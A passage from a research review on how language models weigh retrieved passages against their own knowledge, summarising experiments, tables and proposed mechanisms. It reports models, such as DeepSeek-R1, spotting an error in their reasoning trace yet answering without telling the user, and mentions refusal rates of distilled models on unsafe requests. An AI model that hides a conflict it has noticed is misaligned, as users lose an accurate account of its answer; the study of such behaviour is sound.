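| Irrelevant | Replies such as "I don't know" | 93% | 94% | 1,311 |

With 100 questions, the figures for correct and incorrect passages have margins of error of 8 or 9 points, so the test could miss a modest difference between the models but not a large one. Both models reproduced false answers more often than true ones, probably because GPT-4o-mini wrote each false passage with a matching answer, while real passages are messier.

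One question is where you cross the Arctic Circle in Norway. The false passage says the circle crosses the mainland at Oslo, but it also places Norway between about 30°N and 58°N and the circle at 66°33′N. By those figures, Norway wouldn't reach the circle.

In its trace, R1 writes that Oslo is in the south and compares the city's latitude, about 59°55′N, with that of the Arctic Circle. It suggests that the passage may contain an error and places the real crossing much further north, near the Saltfjellet mountains. It then concludes "I have to go with what's written there" and answers only "Oslo", without mentioning the possible error.

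R1 seems to have treated the question as being about the passage. It almost always answered "I don't know" when the passage was irrelevant, which fits this interpretation because it could presumably have answered some of those questions from memory. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that R1 recognises conflicts and explicitly chooses the supplied text. They support this with example traces but don't report how often it happens.

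They also don't limit the test to questions that R1 could answer unaided, so some of the 78% may involve no conflict. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) applies that limit to two non-reasoning models. When all the context was wrong, GPT-4o abandoned 57% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1 abandoned 56%.

R1's responses were about six times as long with irrelevant passages as with false ones, and it repeatedly went over the missing information in its traces. By contrast, Do and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote shorter traces with retrieved documents than without them. An unusually long trace may therefore be an easily measured sign that retrieval has failed.

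### Mislabelled examples

In a second experiment, Marjanović and colleagues put R1's knowledge in conflict with examples instead of a passage. R1 had to label film-review snippets as positive or negative. The prompt contained 16 examples of each label and no instructions, and the team reversed some of the labels. They scored R1's answers against the true labels.

| Share of examples mislabelled | Accuracy by the true labels | Average trace, in tokens |
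|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

R1's prior knowledge mattered most when the context was ambiguous. When every label was wrong, R1 almost always gave the reversed label, which was reasonable because the examples were the only description of the task. When half were wrong, the examples favored neither the ordinary nor the reversed labels, and R1 gave the ordinary label 74% of the time.

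The traces were longest when three-quarters of the labels were wrong, because no simple rule fitted all the examples. In one case R1 proposed that the label depended on whether the snippet contained an even number of "e"s. V3 wasn't tested this way, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from reasoning training.

### Conflicts that stay in the trace

In the Arctic Circle example, a user who saw only the answer would not know that the trace had found an error. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, measured how often this happens in five frontier models. They wrote false documents for 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without them. They also used two older collections of false passages. The models picked an answer from a list and justified it in a few sentences, and a language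 model judged whether the justification or the trace mentioned the conflict.

The models chose the false answer in most cases, except on FaithEval, which has the most obviously counterfactual claims. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents, which the models flagged least often, also misled them most often.

Gemini and the two open-weight models flagged the conflict substantially more often in their traces than in their justifications, as R1 did with Oslo. Claude did the reverse. An operator who logs traces could therefore catch some conflicts that users never see, but the number depends on the model.

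Every model was more likely to keep the correct answer when it mentioned the conflict in its justification. That doesn't prove that making a model mention conflicts would make it more accurate, because a firmly held belief could cause it both to mention the conflict and to keep its answer.

Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic writing tasks based on the false documents, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 complied more often, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. No model became consistently more careful as the stakes, the formality of the document and the riskiness of the subject increased.

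### Thinking on and off under conflict

Direct comparisons are scarce, and they don't show a consistent effect of reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off, along with R1 and V3. The 200 questions covered the 100 most famous and 100 most obscure subjects in a sample from PopQA. Each question came with a false document under three kinds of prompt, for about 600 responses per model.

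| Pair | Followed the document, thinking off or ordinary model | Followed the document, thinking on or reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 284 | 262 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 286 | 298 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 259 | 251 |

These totals appear to include the 200 runs per model in which the prompt said to use only the document. Every model followed the document in at least 95% of those runs. Leaving out about 195 responses for each model makes the differences look larger, and Claude and Gemini still move in opposite directions. Claude followed the document about 89 times with thinking off and 67 times with it on, while Gemini followed it about 91 times with thinking off and 103 times with it on.

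All the prompts also told the models to reason step by step before answering, so even the models with thinking off wrote out their reasoning. The test therefore measures only what a separate thinking trace adds to that written reasoning. A comparison with immediate answers might give different results.

Other evidence is just as mixed. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds contradictions to the evidence given to several models, including the reasoning model o3-mini and the ordinary model Mistral Large. It reports that contradictions in text lowered both models' scores by 23.4 points, while contradictions in structured facts lowered o3-mini's score by 39.1 points and Mistral Large's by 31.3. In the CoPE test described earlier, false contexts lowered o3's grounding score by about as much as GPT-4o's. The reasoning models tested by Do and colleagues kept their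 correct answers more often when retrieval failed, but in those cases the retriever had missed evidence, not returned planted contradictions.

A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to whether it will follow the document or its own knowledge. In one of Jeripity Venkata's examples, a document falsely called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Under two different prompts, Claude wrote that Seki is an astronomer, co-discovered a comet and teaches guitar, but it accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Across 71 such reversals, the two explanations were nearly as similar to each other as explanations that led to the same answer.

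### What the prompt asks for

Instructions have a much larger effect than thinking. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations:

- The model sees a question and one contradicting passage. The quality of the passage matters most.
- The model has already answered when the passage arrives. Its familiarity with the fact matters most.
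- The prompt says which source to trust. The instruction matters most.

The test used 450 PopQA questions and one-sentence false passages. Wikipedia page views served as the measure of each subject's fame. The last column of the table comes from a separate run on 100 questions. All figures are percentages of answers that followed the false passage.

| Model | Passage alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
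|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the prompt instead said to use only the document, all five models followed the document 100% of the time. A model that usually follows the passage may still be able to resist it. Gemini almost always followed the passage by default, even after giving its own answer, but rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge.

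The first column partly reflects what the models didn't know, because they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly unaided. But when a prompt reminded Claude of its own earlier answer and then gave the false passage, Claude still followed the passage on 93% of the questions it had answered correctly.

Ordinary RAG resembles the first situation, since the model receives the passages with the question. A chat assistant that answers, searches, then answers again is closer to the second. For some models, the earlier answer has much effect only if it is a real turn in the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the passage 98.2% of the time when its earlier answer was only reported in the prompt, and 84.0% when the answer appeared as its own previous message.

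The greater resistance on famous subjects is consistent with *ClashEval* (2024), an early benchmark of conflicts between retrieved text and memory, which found that models resisted false passages more when they were already confident in an answer. Fame is only a rough stand-in for confidence. Jeripity Venkata also checked whether resistance varied with how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that it didn't. Most of the questions concern stable facts, such as who directed a film, so this result doesn't rule out the stronger resistance that other researchers have found for facts that change.

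Instructions worked less well in *Task Matters*. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its beliefs. The difference from Jeripity Venkata's 100% may come from the passages. A one-sentence passage states the answer outright, while the longer ones in *Task Matters* often require paraphrase or inference, where prior knowledge can interfere more easily. When models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, a conflict with their beliefs had little effect.

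### Longer contexts and disagreeing passages

Long contexts seem to make models rely more on memory. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) used WhoQA, a dataset in which several passages give different answers for the same name. For each model, they chose 300 cases where it consistently gave the same answer without a passage. They supplied a passage that either agreed or conflicted with that answer and padded it with irrelevant text.

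Both models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did worse with conflicting passages, and they answered from memory more often as the padding got longer. For Llama, the gap between agreeing and conflicting passages reached 10 points. Both are small, older models without reasoning training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Even so, a tester who measures conflict with one short passage should repeat the test at the length the real system uses.

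Improving a model's use of long contexts can make it worse at answering from memory. Fu and colleagues tried STRING, a technique that changes how a model represents the positions of words. The models got better at questions that depended on the context, but worse at questions where the context was useless.

Real retrievers often return passages that contradict one another. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 15,058 web documents for 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. When all the documents opposed a model's initial answer, several paraphrases of one document reversed it more often than several independent documents did. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 73.7% with paraphrases and 67.3% with independent documents. However, when independent documents did change an answer, it took an average of 1.3 of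 them, compared with about 2 paraphrases.

Documents near the start of the prompt also had more influence than later ones. Larger models changed their answers less. Naphade's fitted curve falls by about a third between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, although model size explains less than half of the variation. Step-by-step prompting changed the average probability of a "yes" by roughly half a point or less, but larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

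An operator can reduce one source of bias by removing near-duplicate passages before they reach the model. Asking the model which document mattered most is less useful. Naphade checked whether Llama-3.1-70B could identify the document whose removal would change its answer most, and it did so on only 26% of the questions.

For disputed questions, the best reply usually gives both answers. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) reports that all eight models it tested found more of the conflicting answers when prompted to look for them, with gains of 7.5 to 27.6 points.

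### When should the passage win?

When a passage wrongly says that the Arctic Circle runs through Oslo, the right answer depends on why the question is being asked. "Oslo" is correct if a teacher is checking whether pupils have read the passage, but it would mislead a traveller who asks where to cross the Arctic Circle.

The model should usually follow the passage when the passage defines the answer, as a contract does for questions about its own terms. For open questions about the world, the passage is only evidence, which the model should weigh against its prior knowledge.

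A model's confidence is an imperfect basis for choosing between its memory and a passage, because it can be sure of a fact that has since changed. If it learned that James Armstrong coaches a team and a new page names his successor, sticking with Armstrong would defeat the purpose of retrieval. Tests that use only false passages give higher scores to models that resist passages in this way.

A simple override rate can't distinguish good resistance from bad. Consider an invented set of 100 conflicts in which the passage is right 80 times and the model's memory is right 20 times. Two models each reject 30 passages:

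| | Selective model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| False passages rejected | 20 | 6 |
| Correct passages rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 62 |

A model that always followed the passage would get 80 answers right, so the selective model's overrides help and the random model's hurt. A useful test therefore needs both correct and false passages, ideally in the proportions the real retriever produces.

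The model can often point out the conflict instead of silently choosing one answer. R1 could have answered that the passage gives Oslo but the circle crosses Norway much further north, which would have helped both the traveller and the teacher. If software needs a single value, the operator can add a separate field for the model to report a conflict.

Conflicts can also cause scoring errors when a model is the judge. In one case from *Task Matters*, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and a model repeated the advice. GPT-4o was supposed to check only whether the response matched the reference answer, which was that home treatment is possible, but it marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between humans. People should check a sample of a model's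 verdicts on conflict tests, especially where the passage is false and the answer follows it.

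## Why reasoning can crowd out the context

Most recent models follow a passage that contradicts their memory, so a general preference for memory can't explain why some reasoning models make poor use of retrieved text. Researchers have proposed five narrower explanations. All are testable, but few experiments have examined them in reasoning models answering from retrieved passages. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as copying random strings, following formatting instructions or answering questions without passages. Several explanations could also be true at once, since a habit learned in training has to work through some mechanism inside the model.

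### Copying gets worse after reasoning

*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether models can still copy from their prompt after reasoning. The prompt contained a long dictionary that paired numeric keys with random strings of letters and digits. In the direct version, the prompt gave a key and the model had to return its string. In the other version, the prompt gave a mathematics problem whose solution was the key, so the model had to solve the problem before it could look up the string.

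The table shows the percentage of correct strings with prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last column gives the number of extra tokens a model wrote when it had to work out the key.

| Model | Key stated | Key from a sum | Key from a sum, with help | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 1,264 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 | −1,973 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 | 91 |
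| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 | 828 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 236 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 393 |

Every model did much worse when it had to solve a sum first, although they still solved most of the sums. Whitecross and Rahimi call this "lost in thought". The effect was more severe with prompts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, where Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 25.5% to 2.2%.

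The "with help" column gives the results of a test of whether the models lost track of the key or failed to copy the string. Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which the model had solved the sum correctly, stopped it where it began the lookup, and inserted the correct key and the exact start of the dictionary entry, so that the model only had to copy the rest. Llama-3.1-8B copied it correctly 40.7% of the time, about half its score when the prompt stated the key. Losing track of the key therefore explains only a small part of the drop in score.

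In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880, then listed more than 250 keys from the table and returned the wrong string. When it was given "2880," and only had to continue the line, it wrote the same wrong string. A random error would be unlikely to produce the same ten characters twice. The model may have accurately copied the string from the wrong row.

The loss occurs when a model writes out reasoning before the lookup, whether or not it is a reasoning model. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model, lost 53.5 points when it had to solve a sum first, while the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 29.1. Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on direct lookup from 82.2% to 72.9%, but raised its accuracy on lookup after a sum from 47.6% to 53.4%. The prompt for the sums asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the model wrote some out even with thinking off. A trace puts more text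 between the dictionary and the answer, which can be worthwhile when the model has to work out what to look up, but doesn't help when the question already states it.

Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the tokens a model writes while reasoning distract it because they resemble what it has to copy. The amount of text alone doesn't explain the losses. ProLong, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on long documents, wrote only 91 extra tokens but lost 71.8 points, and the distilled Llama model wrote less for the sums than for direct lookup. A judge model found that the distilled model attempted the lookup in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the sum, so it may often have failed without trying to copy anything.

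The two tasks also differ in when the key is available. Some direct prompts state the key before the dictionary, so the model can recognise the right entry as it reads. With a sum, the model reads the whole dictionary before it has worked out the key. A control would put unrelated text, as long as the reasoning, between the dictionary and the lookup. If copying got just as bad, the content of the reasoning would not be the cause.

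These results probably overstate the problem for most RAG systems. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one wrong character makes a random string wrong. A model can't reconstruct such a string from its meaning, as it can a sentence like "James Armstrong coached the team", which has several correct wordings. In the multi-hop tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3 models gained about as much from passages with thinking on as with it off. The risk is greater for text that a model must reproduce exactly, such as part numbers, doses and legal references.

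### Attention moves to the model's own words

Language models draw on earlier text through components called attention heads. For each new token, a head scores every earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all earlier tokens*

An attention head's weights sum to one across all tokens, so a long reasoning trace can leave less weight for the retrieved passages. Suppose a passage has 300 tokens and each gets four times the weight of a token in the trace. Ignoring the rest of the prompt, the passage gets 86% of the weight after 200 tokens of reasoning and 29% after 3,000. A head can avoid this dilution by giving much higher scores to the few tokens it needs, so we need measurements to know whether the dilution happens.

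*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) is usually cited for the claim that reasoning models attend mostly to their own reasoning. Its attention maps, from a safety benchmark, show later reasoning attending mainly to earlier reasoning and hardly at all to the prompt. The researchers then inserted a short statement at the start of the trace that the model was a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer than 20% of unsafe requests without it and far more with it. The statement had less effect when inserted later in the trace.

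The result shows that text in the trace can strongly influence a model, but that text was an instruction about conduct, and there were no retrieved passages. A model might attend much less to a general safety reminder than to a page that answers the question.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, also measured attention to instructions, but more systematically. They used one benchmark of simple requirements, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, and another with more complex combinations. When told to reason step by step, 13 of 14 models met a smaller share of the requirements on the simple benchmark than without that instruction, and all 14 did on the complex one. Llama-3-8B's share on the simple benchmark fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

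To look for a cause, Li and colleagues located the words in each prompt that stated a requirement. They averaged the attention to those words over all heads and layers while the model wrote its answer, then compared the two runs:

*attention drop = average attention without reasoning − average attention with reasoning*

The drop was positive in most cases. This proves little by itself, because the run with reasoning spreads the same total weight over more text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was larger on average when reasoning made the answer worse than when it made the answer better. This result is more informative, but it is still a correlation in one very small model.

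Two other results count against a simple dilution account. Longer reasoning should dilute attention more, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions. The losses were also small for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on the simple benchmark with thinking on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below V3.

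Their reading of individual answers suggests another mechanism. Reasoning often led models to focus on the content and miss a mechanical requirement, or to add a helpful explanation that the prompt had ruled out. These explanations resemble R1's additions to news summaries. A model can attend to an instruction and still add seemingly useful material.

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed models' attention directly, which gives better evidence that diluted attention causes errors. Models received a list of links between points and had to find the path from one point to another. Each point on the path had only one outgoing link, so each step only required finding the right line in the list. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%.

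Some attention heads specialise in finding relevant text, and Ye and colleagues measured how much attention those heads gave to each link. At most steps, the correct link stayed among the 5% of links with the most attention, even in the longest lists, but the total attention on it fell sharply as the lists grew.

Ye and colleagues then used these heads to pick out the relevant tokens at each step and raised the score of those tokens in every head:

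*new score = old score + log β, for the selected tokens*

The method multiplies each selected token's attention weight by β, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With β = 2, tokens that held 10% of the weight would then hold about 18%. This raised Qwen3-8B's scores by up to 25% (relative) on two benchmarks with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Since nothing else about the model changed, weak attention to the relevant text must have caused some of the errors.

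The experiment varied the length of the prompt, though, not the length of the reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) is more relevant. It reports that earlier reasoning in the same context draws attention away from the problem a model is currently solving, and suggests letting models summarise their progress and discard the working. But that earlier reasoning was about other problems, and the models weren't asked to answer from passages.

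Attention can't be the whole explanation either. *Reasoning Shift* cites earlier work in which long contexts lowered performance even when researchers forced models to attend only to the relevant tokens. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025) moved the passages from the prompt into the trace in *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. If models neglect passages because those passages are outside the trace, the move should help even when every passage is relevant. With only gold passages, it helped Qwen3-8B but made little difference to the larger models, which suggests that those models were already reading useful passages in the prompt well enough.

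A direct test would keep the passages fixed, vary only the length of the trace, and boost attention to the passages at each length. If the attention account is right, the boost should help most after long traces.

### Copying heads and stored knowledge

A model can also attend to the right words and then fail to use them. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the result. Both add their output to a running representation, and the model predicts the next token from its final state. Earlier research found that some heads mainly copy, and that feed-forward layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The copying heads and the feed-forward layers could therefore favor different next tokens.

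Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this competition in Llama-2-7B, using RAG answers in which people had marked unsupported or contradictory statements. They built one score for each side. For the context, they took the 10% of context tokens that a head attended to most and compared them with the token that the model was writing:

*external context score = cosine similarity (average of the attended tokens, token being written)*

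Cosine similarity is high when two representations point in the same direction. For stored knowledge, they read off the model's prediction of the next token before and after each feed-forward layer and measured how much the layer had changed it:

*parametric knowledge score = distance (prediction before the layer, prediction after the layer)*

Answers with hallucinations had lower context scores in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and higher knowledge scores in the later feed-forward layers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination also tended to be copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41 to 0.46. According to Sun and colleagues, the heads sometimes missed the relevant text, but more often they attended to it and the model lost the information afterwards.

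The result for the 1,006 heads is weaker evidence than it seems. Answers that repeat the context usually resemble it more than hallucinated answers do, so the score would differ between them whatever the heads were doing. The knowledge score also counts every change a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, including changes to grammar and style. Sun and colleagues call both scores proxies.

Their interventions provide stronger evidence. When they added noise to the copying heads' attention or amplified the suspect feed-forward layers, the model assigned a lower probability to truthful answers. Doing the same to other heads and layers had much less effect. They also strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers whenever the scores indicated a likely hallucination, and GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful overall. So these components affect whether an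 answer stays faithful to its source, at least in small Llama models.

More knowledge doesn't necessarily give a model more to override the context with. In Sun and colleagues' data, the feed-forward layers contributed less when the model had learned the answer and answered truthfully than when it hadn't and hallucinated. Supplied text can also suppress a model's knowledge. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models abandoned their correct answers in over 60% of cases when a passage was added, even an irrelevant one.

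Components don't have strictly separate roles either. Jeripity Venkata describes research by Jin and colleagues (2024) that identified "memory heads" as well as "context heads", so some attention heads also help to recall stored facts, though these labels describe only what a head mostly does.

Sun and colleagues tested only Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, so their work doesn't show that reasoning makes models rely more on stored knowledge. But in their work, as in the dictionary and path tasks, a model could locate the relevant text and still fail to use it in the answer. In the dictionary task, models given the start of the right entry still failed to complete it. In the path task, specialised heads found the right line, but the models often didn't follow it.

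To test the role of reasoning, researchers could compute both scores for one model with thinking on and off, using the same questions and passages. They should score the trace and the final answer separately, because stored knowledge might distort how the model interprets a passage in the trace, and the final answer would then copy that error.

### Falling back on a familiar solution

On harder problems, a model may recognise the type of question and apply its usual solution while citing the supplied documents. Suppose a paper in the prompt states a formula that holds only under an unusual condition. A model that remembers the textbook version could cite the paper, apply the textbook formula and get a wrong answer that looks grounded because of the citation.

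The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, a benchmark from the technology company ByteDance and the open research community M-A-P. PhD students wrote questions with definite answers, based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025. For each question, they listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas, and collected a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average, none of which states the answer. Some are relevant documents, which contain those concepts, and the rest are distractors, which cover the same topic without them.

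The students kept a question only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1 failed it three times without the concepts. With the concepts, the model had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts. Fourteen models then answered each question under four conditions. The last column of the table, from an analysis of five of the models, shows how many of the required concepts their reasoning used.

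| Supplied with the question | Average accuracy, 14 models | Required concepts used, 5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| The concepts themselves | 75.4% | 68.6% |
| Relevant documents | 62.9% | 28.0% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% | 27.8% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with the question alone. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.2% to 53.7%, so with the documents it must have missed at least 16% of the questions it got right without them. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 49.3% to 40.0%.

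The benchmark paper calls this "reasoning mode switching failure". In its account, the documents lead a model to abandon a workable approach based on its own knowledge, but the model then fails to build a new one from the evidence. In a different failure, the context has too little effect, and the model runs a familiar solution and ignores the documents. The paper describes this second pattern as frequent but doesn't report how often it occurred.

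The last column of the table offers some indirect evidence for that second pattern. The five models appear to have used about 28% of the required concepts whether or not they had documents that contained them, yet relevant documents raised their accuracy from 55.2% to 61.7%. The documents may have helped in ways the labels missed. ByteDance's own Doubao model extracted the concepts from the traces, matched them to the required list and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect the whole analysis.

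Distraction may explain the drop in accuracy better than a failure to switch modes. All 14 models scored higher with only relevant documents than with none, by 7 points on average, so they could evidently switch to using documents in that setting. Adding distractors lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and adding more lowered it further.

Part of the loss could come from truncated inputs rather than from models ignoring the evidence. To fit some models' limits, the benchmark cut long inputs to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. A single theoretical paper can be longer than that. If the limit applied to the whole set of documents, adding distractors could have pushed relevant text out of the prompt.

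The score of 55.9% without documents is also surprisingly high, since questions were included only if a strong model failed them three times. The newer models may know more, or the grader may be too lenient. Either way, many of the questions didn't require the documents, so the experiment measures how often documents make answers worse as well as how well models use them.

The benchmark can't show that reasoning causes the problem, because it doesn't compare the same model with thinking on and off. The losses also don't look inevitable for reasoning models. GPT-5.2 gained 5.3 points from the full set and Gemini 3 Flash gained 5.5, while the slightly older GPT-5.1 lost 2.8.

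Even when the models received the concepts directly, they got about a quarter of the questions wrong. They sometimes applied a concept out of order, left out one of several conditions, or replaced an unfamiliar procedure with a standard one. Better retrieval wouldn't fix these errors, since the models already had the concepts they needed.

A more decisive experiment would alter a formula in the relevant document so that a correct derivation leads to a different answer. A model that uses the document should then change its derivation, while one following a familiar solution will not. Running the test first without distractors would show whether the model ignores the document even when nothing competes with it.

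### Training that rewards only the answer

The training-incentive hypothesis is that reasoning can crowd out the context because of training like DeepSeek-R1's, which rewards correct final answers. The mathematics and coding problems in that training usually contain everything needed to solve them, so the model gets a lot of practice relying on its own derivations and little checking them against a document. If that habit carries over to RAG, the model may treat retrieved passages as optional.

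*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) shows that rewarding a model only for its answer can unintentionally reinforce false statements in its reasoning. Suppose a model is asked to name the highest mountain. Its reasoning trace places Mount Everest in Arizona, then retracts this, and the model correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the false statement.

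They trained six open models on factual questions and extracted false statements from traces that had led to correct answers. At later points in training, they turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and checked whether the model picked it:

*memorisation score = average recall after the training step − recall just before it*

Recall of the false statements rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with only 0.17 points for false statements that the models produced on questions outside the training set. Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to recall. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would produce these statements unprompted, but their probability as free text also rose.

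The effect was strongest on hard questions, and the reward formula for DeepSeek-R1 may explain why. If one of 16 attempts at a question is correct, that attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9. If 12 are correct, each gets about +0.6. A trace that reaches the right answer by luck on a hard question therefore influences the model much more than a correct trace on an easier one, and training reinforces any errors it contains.

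Rewarding correct answers could also reinforce traces in which the model skims a passage and gets the right answer from memory. Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment shows that rewarding the answer reinforces the whole trace, but they used no retrieved passages, so it doesn't show that models learn to neglect evidence.

Whitecross and Rahimi made a comparison that is closer to RAG. Their model averaged 71.3 on a mix of tasks when its training included a reward for quoting the right evidence, and 65.5 when it didn't. The version without that reward still scored 88.6% on looking up a string after a sum, far above the original model, partly because its training included such tasks and a special copying mechanism. So a model can learn to use its context without a separate reward for evidence if its training questions require the context. The choice of training problems may matter as much as the reward.

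Some evidence fits the idea that training is responsible, not the trace itself. Pasting R1's reasoning into V3's prompt didn't make V3's summaries less faithful, so the cause of R1's additions may lie in its weights. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model distilled from R1 met only 30.9% of simple requirements, compared with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. That gap is far larger than the effect of asking either model to reason step by step. But the distillation started from a mathematics model, which could account for much of the difference.

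R1 followed false passages as often as V3 did, which counts against a broad version of the hypothesis, that R1 was trained to disregard supplied text in general. The hypothesis is also hard to check against newer models, because companies rarely publish enough to show how much of those models' training involved working with documents.

Testing the hypothesis requires a training experiment. Researchers would start several copies of a model from the same checkpoint and reward them only for correct answers, training some on self-contained problems and others on questions that require a passage. If the hypothesis is right, only the first group should end up with a lower rescue rate on questions with sufficient context. A third group with an added reward for evidence would show whether that reward matters once the model has suitable problems.

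### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for any of these causes, a tester should check that the retrieved passages fit the step the model is working on, because a poor match produces the same symptoms. Prompt access is enough to run most of the copying test and the altered-document test. The attention and component tests require the model's weights, and the training test requires enough computing power to train several copies of the model.

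| Proposed cause | Telltale sign | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fails after reasoning | The model identifies the right entry but gets an exact number, code or name wrong | Ask for the same string immediately, after reasoning and after unrelated text of equal length. Copying should be worst after reasoning |
| Attention moves to the trace | With the same passages, accuracy falls as the trace gets longer | Vary the length of the trace and boost attention to the passages. The boost should help most after long traces |
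| Stored knowledge outweighs copying | Unsupported words have low context scores and high knowledge scores | Strengthen copying heads and weaken late feed-forward layers, with thinking on and off. The change should help more with thinking on |
| The model runs a familiar solution | It cites a document, but its derivation would be the same without it | Alter a formula in the document. The derivation should stay the same |
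| Training rewards only the answer | The deficit appears after reasoning training and remains with thinking off | Train copies of one checkpoint on self-contained problems or on questions that need passages. Only the first group should develop the deficit |

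## Repairs that need no retraining

An operator can change how a model uses retrieved passages without changing the model's weights. The options range from adding a sentence to the prompt to building a system with its own document collection or helper models. Most help with one kind of passage but hurt with another.

### Rewriting the prompt

Tao and colleagues used CoPE to compare several prompts. The original prompt only asked the model to tell them about a topic. The strict prompt told the model to use only the supplied text. The balanced prompt told it to draw on every part of the text and not to omit details that seemed less relevant. The combined prompt included both instructions. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.2 90B's statements that the context supported when the context contained 50 sentences.

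| Prompt | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Strict | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Balanced | 61.5 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Combined | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 73.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Combined with chain-of-thought | 75.1 | 78.3 | 76.9 |

(Tao and colleagues give both chain-of-thought rows the same label, so this table assumes that the lower scores belong to the plain version.)

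The combined prompt scored highest in all three languages, and its answers drew more evenly on the early and late parts of the text. The balanced prompt on its own lowered the English score by 9 points, so an operator who asks for full coverage should also forbid additions.

Adding chain-of-thought instructions sharply reduced recall of the context, mainly because the reasoning used up much of the token limit and left a short answer. Tao and colleagues also suggest that reflection leads the model beyond the text, but the share of the answer supported by the text rose slightly. Adding the combined instructions to the chain-of-thought prompt lengthened Llama's English answers by less than 30%. A reasoning model already writes a trace, so an operator has little reason to ask for more reasoning in the answer.

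The combined prompt also raised the supported share in summaries, from 83.2% to 90.5% for meeting transcripts and from 77.4% to 83.1% for collections of tweets. The summaries' overlap with human-written ones barely changed.

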